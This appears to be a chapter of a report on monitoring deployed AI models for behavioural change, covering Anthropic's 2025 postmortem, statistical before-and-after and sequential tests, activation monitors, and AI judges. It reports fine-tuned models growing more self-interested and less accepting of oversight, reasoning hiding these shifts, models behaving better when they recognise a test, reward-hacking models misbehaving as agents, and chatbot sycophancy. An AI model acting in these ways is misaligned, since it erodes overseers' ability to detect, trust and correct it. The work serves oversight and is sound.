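Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August 2025 without any intended change to the models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes separate faults in the systems that run them.

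| Fault | Period in 2025 | Known extent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; fixes complete by 16 September on Anthropic's own platform | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Degraded answers |
| A wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August to 2 September | Three models; share of requests not given | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
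| A bug in the software that prepares models for those chips | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The routing fault shows that an average can mislead. The fault began small and grew on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were then likely to go there too. As a result, some users had a persistently worse system while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other.

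This would have been hard to detect with a standard test. If a model usually scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move its score by about 2.5 points either way. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers, the fault could spoil at most eight answers, lowering the score by 0.8 points. Even if 16% went to the wrong servers and one in ten of those answers was spoiled, the score would fall by only 1.6 points.

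Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and says they missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong. With the chip-software bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month.

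Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a plan to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server can't reveal that real requests are going elsewhere. The Claude Code problems of 2026 suggest that this was not enough. Early complaints again looked like normal variation, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults at first. One of its remedies was to have more employees use the exact version the public gets.

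### ChatGPT-5, tested twice under one name

The company eventually explained what had happened in the Claude cases, but outsiders often have only the measurements. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusions or conspiracy theories. Another AI model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and a grader counted helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

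Researchers compared their own results from October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. Both runs accessed ChatGPT-5 under the same model name through OpenAI's API (the interface that software uses), with the same 14 opening prompts and the same version of GPT-5 as grader. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one, but in October helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar ratio.

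The measuring tool probably didn't change, because a change in the grader or the simulated user should also have moved the older GPT-4o's scores, which were roughly the same in both months. Some difference in set-up remains possible, since fourteen conversations are few and different teams ran the two tests. The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI changed the model behind the name and that the change improved it. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish what changed, and their comparison does not show whether OpenAI intended it, so we can't tell whether this was drift or a planned update.

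The study also found differences between the chat window and the API that a careless monitor could mistake for drift. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window, and it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, although OpenAI offers this API access for evaluating how the chat model behaves. A certifier who took a baseline through the API and later tested the chat window would record a large change even if both tests ran on the same day.

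## Testing whether one system has changed

A before-and-after test has to keep everything except the version the same, as the gap between ChatGPT's chat window and its API shows. The tester puts the same questions to the approved version and the current one, through the same interface and with the same settings, then compares the scores. The scores will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The tester therefore has to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

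### Running the comparison

Suppose the software firm behind the claims assistant wants to replace the underlying model and check that the assistant still behaves as approved. A sound test has five steps.

1. **Fix the questions.** Before seeing any answers, the firm writes questions about burst pipes and car accidents, and some on other subjects, since a change can spread beyond the task that caused it. It words each question in several ways.
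2. **Ask each version more than once.** The repeats show how much a version disagrees with itself.
3. **Score the answers.** The scorer is usually another AI model with written criteria. It should not know which version wrote an answer.
4. **Pair the results.** The firm compares the two versions question by question.
5. **Put error bars on the difference.** The calculation treats all wordings of one question as a single cluster.

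*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the same questions reduces only prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. In that case, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

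Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls it, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even make the score noisier. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that even at temperature zero the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the server processes the prompt alongside different requests.

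Pairing the two versions' answers to each question makes a test much more sensitive. Suppose the firm asks 1,000 questions with known answers, and the score falls from 80% to 77.5%. If the firm treats the two scores as independent, chance could easily explain the gap. But suppose only the old version got 55 of the questions right, and only the new version got another 30 right. If the versions were equally good, each of these 85 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The versions were both right or both wrong on the other 915 questions, so those don't show which is better. Kübler and colleagues use this method, a form of McNemar's test from 1947, to detect falls in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

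Clustering, where test questions are related to each other, makes a score less certain. Six wordings of a question about burst pipes give less information than six separate questions, because a model that gets one wording wrong will probably get the others wrong too. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty, tripled once he allowed for clusters. Error bars that allow for clusters can be calculated by having a computer draw whole questions at random, with all their wordings, recalculate the difference thousands of times, and measure the spread of the results.

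### How many answers it takes

Suppose the firm wants to distinguish the assistant's approved rate of 0.4% harmful answers from a rate of 0.9%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. This second figure is the test's *power*. For one answer to each of *n* independent questions per version, Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

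*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. The bracket measures how much yes-or-no outcomes vary at these rates:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.00398 + 0.00892) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,050

The firm therefore needs about 4,050 independent answers from each version. It should expect 16 of them to be harmful at the lower rate and 36 at the higher. Pairing reduces the number needed if both versions tend to fail on the same questions. Clustering increases it. In Kaplan's data, correlation between wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would mean about 12,000 answers from each version.

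The claims assistant's limit is 0.5%, much closer to its baseline of 0.4%. Distinguishing the two rates takes about 70,000 answers per version, more than the assistant gives in a month. A before-and-after test of ordinary questions is therefore not sensitive enough to detect so small a rise reliably.

The firm could detect a change with fewer answers by asking harder questions. If the old version failed on 20% of them and the new one on 30%, the firm would need only about 290 answers from each version. Kübler and colleagues likewise recommend removing questions whose result is unlikely to change between versions. The failure rate on harder questions doesn't describe ordinary use, though, so this test can show that the assistant has changed but not whether more than 0.5% of the answers customers get are now harmful.

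### Calibrating the test

A laboratory checks a scale by weighing the same object twice and by weighing objects of known mass. In October 2026, Kaplan, an adjunct lecturer at Stanford, applied this idea to behavioural tests of AI models. He adapted a method from a study published a month earlier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) measured whether techniques for running models more cheaply made their answers worse.

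The October study tested two openly available models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan used three sets of questions and measured the share of answers that were *aligned*, meaning they showed the intended behaviour.

| Question set | Aligned answer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Declines resources, access or autonomy that the task does not need | 30 questions, six wordings each |
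| Oversight acceptance | Accepts being stopped or modified, without conditions | 30 questions, six wordings each |
| Harmful requests | Refuses | 35 questions from the public benchmark HarmBench, one wording each |

Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight sets after a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour. In that run, training Qwen on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the oversight acceptance score by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. Because picking the largest effects tends to exaggerate them, Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study.

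The null test compares a system with itself. Each version answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers is zero. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% error bars excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. They excluded zero once for oversight and never for harmful requests. A 3-point difference in self-interest scores between two versions is therefore not good evidence of a change.

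The earlier study had a stricter null test. Kaplan ran a model with a speed-up technique that, in theory, leaves the probability of every answer the same, so any measured difference would point to a software mistake. During development, this test exposed two mistakes that asking a model the same question twice in the normal way would have missed.

Running the test on models that have been changed by known amounts shows whether it detects a real change. Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful from none to all of them. The version trained only on correct advice served as the reference. This separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general, which can also weaken refusals. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score was 96.6% after training on correct advice and 84.5% after training on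 harmful advice. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 79% to 62%.

**The accounting of noise** shows that more questions would improve this test much more than a better scorer would. When the scorer rated the same 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The scorer accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, while the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96%.

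Kaplan used the remaining noise to calculate the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so the test could miss even a large fall in refusals. Halving any of these figures requires four times as many questions.

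**The bound on "no change"** is the largest shift the test could have missed. Kaplan takes the 90% error bars around a result and finds the smallest range centred on zero that contains them. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score at a 75% dose was 1.2 points below the reference, and the bound was 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the 25% dose lowered the score by 4.7 points, and the bound was 9.2 points. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, so a careless report would list both as "no significant change", even though the second result is consistent with a serious decline. Whether the second result should count against the developer depends on who has the burden of proof.

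### When reasoning hides a change

Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The table gives changes in percentage points from the version trained on correct advice. It also gives the share of answers to new medical questions that the scorer labelled harmful.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest score, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
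| Self-interest score, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest score, Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the harmful training appeared to have little effect on Qwen until the dose reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same trained model got steadily worse as the dose rose. A certifier who tested only the default setting at the 75% dose would have approved a model that scored 30 points lower on alignment with reasoning off. Operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save time or money, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026.

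Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the shift. In another experiment, Kaplan limited the model to 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), which usually cut the reasoning off before it was complete. At the 75% dose, this still reduced the self-interest shift from 21 points to 5. When he replaced the reasoning with meaningless text, such as repeated dots, the shift was 15 points, compared with 23 with no text. The benefit of meaningless text is uncertain because only one of four such comparisons excluded zero.

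These results fit several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. Finally, reasoning could bring every version close to a perfect score, leaving little room for differences, but this cannot account for a hidden shift of 30 points.

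Deliberate concealment is a less likely explanation. Kaplan scored the end of the model's written reasoning separately and found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of cases. This check was rough because he had validated the scorer on answers rather than reasoning.

Kaplan also found a sign of change that didn't require a scorer. The original Qwen almost never ran out of its 8,000-token allowance before answering. After fine-tuning on correct advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of questions, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, it did so on 40%. A certifier could easily count these failures, but the count would not show whether the model had become more dangerous.

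### Reading a model's internal activations

A tester with access to a model's internals can look for changes before the model writes an answer. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Some traits, such as sycophancy, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Researchers call these directions *persona vectors*. A shift in the activations along the sycophancy vector suggests that the model has become more inclined to flatter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes persona vectors as a way to monitor traits and detect behavioural shifts caused by fine-tuning.

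Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor from seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. It works as follows:

1. For each trait, they give the original model instructions that express it and instructions that contradict it, each followed by the same 30 questions.
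2. They subtract the average activations under the contradicting instructions from those under the expressing ones. The result is the direction for that trait.
3. At intervals during fine-tuning, they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activations have moved along each direction.
4. A statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs with known outcomes, converts the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.

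The monitor was tested on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using three training datasets that were not used to fit it. A checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. A monitor based on a single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5% of safe ones.

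The alarm rarely gave early warning. In 24 dangerous training runs, it came before the answers crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Its main advantage is that checking activations takes fewer resources than behavioural testing, so a developer can check them often and run the behavioural tests only after an alarm.

Kaplan used the same published code on his own fine-tuned models. In Qwen, at the 75% dose, the power-seeking reading and the self-interest score with reasoning off had each moved 71% of the way to their values at the 100% dose. With reasoning on, the self-interest score had hardly moved. In Llama, at the 75% dose, the power-seeking reading had moved 94% of the way and the self-interest score 61%. Readings and behaviour therefore moved together when the models answered directly, though not always in proportion, but they did not move together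 when Qwen reasoned first.

But harmless training can also move a model's activations. Training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the additional movement from harmful content, without making the model's answers more self-interested. Nghiem and colleagues also found large movements after harmless training, reaching 72% of the size of the harmful shift in one model. Their monitor could still distinguish the two because it used the pattern across all seven traits, not just the size of the movement. A developer who measures only one trait needs a matched harmless fine-tune for comparison.

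Testers can also look for changes without a list of traits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning and found several associated with misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona". Such a comparison could reveal a change that nobody had thought to look for.

All these methods require access to the model's activations, which an insurer does not have if it rents the model through an API. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor also needs saved checkpoints and past training runs that include dangerous examples. When they applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without adjustment, their best version missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's own training runs cut the misses to 16%. The monitor also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and refitting did not make it reliable. An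 internal monitor is therefore best suited to a developer that repeatedly fine-tunes the same approved model.

### Errors in the AI scorer

An AI scorer makes mistakes, and it may be less capable than the model it judges. Kaplan replies that a before-and-after test needs a consistent scorer more than a perfect one. If the scorer is biased in the same way for both versions, the biases cancel out and the comparison still shows the change, unless the scorer can't detect any part of it.

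This reply is mostly right, but the errors do not cancel completely. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a scorer by its sensitivity and specificity. Applied to harmful answers, sensitivity is the share of them that the scorer catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If both stay constant, his equation for the measured rate implies:

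measured change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a scorer catches 90% of the claims assistant's harmful answers and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. If the true rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, the measured rate rises from 1.36% to 1.80%. The measured increase is close to the true one, but most of the answers marked as harmful are false positives. They add so much noise that the firm would need about 12,300 answers per version instead of 4,050. Kaplan's finding that a better scorer would barely help applies to tests like his, where failures are fairly common. When failures are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than real failures.

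A scorer that treats the versions differently is a more serious problem. Suppose the new version writes more curtly, and the scorer now marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful. The measured rate would rise from 1.36% to 2.35% even if the assistant were no more harmful than before. The null test could not detect this, because it compares a version only with itself.

Fiedler found such differences when AI judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on the other's. On maths questions, the models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but this judge's raw marks showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. The two models came from different companies, and two versions of the same model should usually be more alike, but an update can change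 an assistant's style enough to affect a scorer.

The usual remedy is to have people label a sample of the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to use such a sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity and correct the measured rate. Fiedler shows that using one model's labeled sample to correct another model's score can make the comparison worse or even reverse it. The software firm should therefore label answers from both the old and new versions.

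Kaplan checked his scorer against labels for 60 replies. A separate AI assistant labeled all of them, and Kaplan labeled some himself. The scorer agreed with the labels 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position. It was less reliable when a model misunderstood the question, but the main findings held when he excluded those replies. A different AI judge, using a seven-point scale, also found no shift at the 75% dose with reasoning on, so a peculiarity of the first scorer is unlikely to explain why the shift was hidden.

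### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, comparing test results can show no change even when its behaviour with real customers has changed a lot. Perfect scoring would not reveal the change, because the test answers would be good.

Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Across the 30 self-interest questions, answers to those that looked more like tests shifted no less than answers to the others. This is some evidence against the objection, but Kaplan wrote the self-interest questions for the study and had no real users' questions to compare them with.

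Kaplan also counted how often Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning. The original model and the medical fine-tunes did so on 11% to 15% of questions. The figure rose to 75% in his experiment with 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt, which had not shifted the model's behaviour. Kaplan thinks this limits the concern, but it could equally be a reason to worry, since a model that behaved well because it recognised the test would produce the same result. He also chose the word list for these counts after seeing the data.

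Other research gives more reason for caution. Kaplan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. He also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

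For the claims assistant, the best defence would be to mix test questions with real customers' questions, stripped of personal details, and to let the assistant use its tools as usual. Activations may offer another check, because Kaplan took his readings while the model was processing the prompt, before it had written anything. But neither Kaplan nor Nghiem and colleagues tested a model that was deliberately hiding a change, so it is unknown whether their methods would expose one.

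### How far the results extend

Kaplan's study is a single-author preprint on two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. AI models helped produce the code, the analyses and drafts of the paper. Most doses had only one training run, and the jump at 90% with reasoning on depends on one run each at 90%, 95% and 99%. Some of these comparisons also used different servers, which could account for differences of up to about 3 points, but not for the 30-point gap between reasoning on and off.

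Kaplan fixed each experiment's main comparison in advance, but calculated the noise figures and the bounds afterwards. The code and individual scores are public, so others can check the arithmetic and repeat the tests.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. This supports Kaplan's decision to report each question set separately, since an average can stay the same while one kind of behaviour gets much worse.

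Evidence on model size is less settled. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and reported that severity increased with size. Yet Kaplan and Nghiem and colleagues produced clear shifts in much smaller models. Differences in training data or tests could explain the conflicting results. Domingues and colleagues warn that measured rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

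Larger models could therefore shift more than Kaplan's did, and nobody has shown whether reasoning would hide the change as well. Kaplan also created every shift by fine-tuning and did not test a commercial provider's update. His figures for the smallest detectable change apply only to his models and questions, so a certifier would have to measure them again for each system it tests.

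## Watching a live system for change

A before-and-after test suits a planned update, because the tester knows when the change happened. But a live system can change without warning, so after each new score the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for more scores. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, defines the alarm time as the first moment a statistic calculated from the scores so far passes a threshold.

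Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. The *false alarm rate* is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time, or number of observations, between a change and the alarm for it. The calculations below assume at first that someone correctly scores all 2,000 of the claims assistant's daily answers.

### Why a daily significance test fails

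Suppose the insurer runs a significance test on each day's answers, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* days is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90 days. Over a year, the insurer would get about 18 false alarms, because the 5% rate applies to each of its 365 tests. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, states the general rule that any such test, repeated without end, will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model.

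In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested for change at the 5% level after every new observation in simulated streams of 1,200 items. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. When Li introduced a change, 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset raised an alarm before the change happened. Li calls this procedure the industry default but offers no survey to support the claim.

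### Control charts

The oldest remedy is to set much wider limits. Walter Shewhart described the control chart in his 1931 book *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*. An inspector plots one measurement per period and raises an alarm if it falls outside:

mean ± *k* × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from a period when the process was running normally, and *k* is often 3. For the claims assistant, the mean is 8 harmful answers a day and the standard deviation is about 2.8. With *k* = 3, the upper limit is 16.5, so the alarm goes off on any day with 17 or more. An unchanged assistant would reach that about once every nine months.

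If the true rate jumped to 0.9%, the assistant would average 18 harmful answers a day. The chart would raise an alarm on about 62% of days, so detection would take 1.6 days on average. A rise to 0.6% would take about ten days to detect, because the chart tests each day separately and does not add up evidence from a long run of slightly bad days. The lower limit is below zero, so a day with no harmful answers would not raise an alarm, although it might mean that the scoring software had broken.

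In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) applied the same rule to groups of language-model agents. They asked every agent a fixed set of questions, combined the answers into one number for the group, and charted it over time. They also used simulations to compare fixed and rolling baselines. The choice between them matters most when agents learn from one another.

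### The cumulative sum

E. S. Page's 1954 paper *Continuous Inspection Schemes* introduced a test that adds up evidence from one observation to the next. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score *S* that starts at zero:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ)

The alarm comes when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The step *z* is the logarithm of how much likelier the latest observation is after the change than before it. To detect a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, the steps are:

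- harmful answer: ln(0.009 ÷ 0.004) = +0.811
- harmless answer: ln(0.991 ÷ 0.996) = −0.005

At the approved rate, the many small subtractions outweigh the few large additions, and the score stays near zero. The "max" stops it from going below zero, so a good month cannot build up credit that would hide a later decline. After a change to 0.9%, the score rises by an average of 0.0023 per answer:

0.009 × 0.811 − 0.991 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0023

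With a threshold of 11.5, the alarm therefore comes after roughly 11.5 ÷ 0.0023 ≈ 5,000 answers, or two and a half days.

By a standard bound, the average gap between false alarms is at least *e*ʰ observations, where *h* is the threshold. For *h* = 11.5, that is about 100,000 answers, or 50 days. The bound is very loose here because the score changes so little with each answer. A closer approximation gives about 70 million answers, or a century. The insurer could therefore lower the threshold to about 6.6. False alarms would then come once every nine months, as with the control chart, and the detection delay would fall to 1.3 days.

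A small increase in delay makes false alarms much rarer. Each extra point on the threshold multiplies the average gap between false alarms by about 2.7, but delays detection by only about 430 answers.

CUSUM's main advantage over the chart is that it detects small changes faster. If it were tuned to detect a rise to 0.6%, with the same nine months between false alarms, it would take about five days to do so, compared with the chart's ten. The version tuned to 0.9%, with its threshold of 11.5, would need about three weeks to detect a rise to 0.6%, which is already above the assistant's safety limit. The insurer should therefore tune the test to the smallest rise it needs to catch.

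Researchers have also used CUSUM to detect changes within a single answer. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to find the step where a model's reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to detect when a model starts making things up, and compares the delay with the theoretical minimum. One version took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, far longer than the minimum, because it wrongly assumed that its 33 measurements had bell-shaped distributions.

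The claims assistant's calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If a storm leads fifteen customers to ask the same question within an hour, and all get the same wrong answer, the score rises by about 12 and the alarm goes off. The wrong answers do real harm, but the assistant may have had that fault since approval. Xie argues more generally that a deployed model's answers depend on earlier ones, because users react to what they read and tools feed results back. An insurer could reduce the problem by counting near-identical questions as one observation.

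### Tests that stay valid at every look

CUSUM controls the average gap between false alarms, so given enough time it will raise one. An *e-process* instead limits the chance of ever raising one. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the assistant's rate is still 0.4% or lower. After each answer, the gambler's wealth *E* becomes:

*E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ × [1 + *λ*ₙ(*x*ₙ − 0.004)]

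Here *x* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The stake *λ* can vary from answer to answer, but the gambler must fix it before seeing the result. If the claim is true, no way of choosing stakes makes a profit on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of wealth ever reaching 1/*α* when the claim is true is at most *α*. With an alarm at 20 units, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the insurer watches and however often it checks.

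Rao and colleagues report that participants in the workshops behind the NIST survey asked how often to monitor and whether "continuous" means continuous. With an e-process, checking more often doesn't add false alarms, so the insurer can choose how often to check based on cost and urgency.

The guarantee can make detection slow. With a constant stake of 1.255, each harmful answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.25 and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.995. The logarithms of these factors are CUSUM's +0.811 and −0.005. But nothing stops the wealth from shrinking, and after a quiet month it would be so small that a rise in the rate of harmful answers to 0.9% would take about 24 days to detect.

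Several methods avoid this. Li sets each stake from earlier results, so the stakes shrink when there is little evidence of change. Farran combines many bets in a mixture, which also gives an estimate of when the change began. However, detection was much slower when only part of the data had changed. Another option is to reset the wealth whenever it falls too low, as CUSUM does. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this reset to detect when a model gets stuck repeating itself. According to the paper, the reset removes the mathematical guarantee, so the developer has to measure the false alarm rate by experiment.

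Li compared an e-process with a calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, on the same streams. Both kept false alarms below 10%. The e-process detected a subtle change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, while the Page–Hinkley test detected it in 8% and 40%. The Page–Hinkley test needed 60 unchanged streams to set its threshold, which a newly launched system would not have. These results come from one author's simulations, with one way of tuning the older test, and do not show that e-processes are always quicker.

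*Conformal test martingales* apply the same betting idea to how unusual each new observation is compared with the earlier ones, which makes them useful when nobody can state a baseline rate. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent version called WATCH that can adapt as conditions change.

### Scoring only a sample

Two claims experts who each spend five minutes on an answer would need a combined 333 hours to check one day's output. If they check a random one in twenty answers, they need about 17. CUSUM still needs about 5,000 scored answers to detect the rise to 0.9%, and collecting them at this rate takes 50 days. Before the rise is detected, the assistant gives about 500 more harmful answers than it would have at the approved rate, compared with about 25 more if the experts score every answer.

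The insurer can shorten this delay somewhat by lowering the threshold. Because there are fewer scored answers per day, a threshold of 8.5 keeps the guaranteed gap between false alarms at 50 days. The delay is then 37 days, still far longer than two and a half days.

An AI scorer can score every answer, but it makes some errors. With the scorer that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful, CUSUM's delay grows from two and a half days to about eight and a half. For this change, that is still much better than scoring only 5% of answers perfectly. At the prices Li measured for short exchanges, scoring 2,000 answers a day would cost about $3 with a strong AI judge and about 40 cents with a weaker one.

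At larger volumes, developers may want to combine a cheap judge with a strong one. Li ran a cheap judge on every item and a strong judge on a random 30%, using the strong scores to correct the cheap ones. This cost 43% as much as using the strong judge on every item, but it missed a decline in one kind of request in 28% of runs. Li also tried sending a larger share of items to the strong judge as evidence of a change built up, which cost less but took longer to detect the change.

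The sample has to stay representative. In the earlier example, a growing share of motor questions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.55%. If the experts kept checking four household answers for every motor answer, they would still measure 0.4%.

### When the truth arrives late or never

If an insurer learns of an error only when a customer disputes a rejected claim six weeks later, even a perfect test would detect it six weeks late. The insurer can also watch other signals that are available sooner.

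| Signal | Possible change in the claims assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More questions about cars | Worse answers to the same questions |
| Outputs | More customers hear that a loss is not covered | Wrong answers that look like the right ones |
| Refusals | The share of declined requests doubles | Harmful answers to requests it accepts |
| Tool use | It searches the policy documents less often | A search that returns an outdated policy |
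| Complaints | More disputes about rejected claims | Customers who never learn that an answer was wrong |
| Fixed test questions | Last month's questions get different answers | Faults on other questions, or on servers the test doesn't reach |

Most of these signals are easy to collect because software can count them without judging whether an answer is right. For the same reason, they show only that something has changed. A rise in refusals could mean that the assistant has become too cautious or that more people are trying to misuse it.

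Complaints carry some information about harm. If one in twenty customers who get a harmful answer complains, and nobody complains without cause, complaints are as informative as scoring one answer in twenty. But complaints arrive later than scores, and the share of people who complain can change. One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected pop-up surveys to attract only unhappy users.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring of radiology AI often depends on informal user feedback, later audits and reports of harm. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, which removes the usual check on errors. Because users report few problems with medical devices, the paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. Their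 readings would provide correct answers to check the system against, which nobody would otherwise collect.

Fixed test questions avoid the long wait, because the insurer already knows the right answers. And because the questions stay the same, changes in what customers ask don't affect the comparison. The test questions should reach the assistant by the same route as customers' messages, so that they can catch faults like Claude's routing error.

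**Checking the AI judge.** Fixed items can also show whether an AI judge has changed. Li keeps a set of answers that people have already scored and periodically has the current judge rescore them. The answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. If the assistant's scores fall while scores on the fixed set stay level, the assistant is the more likely cause.

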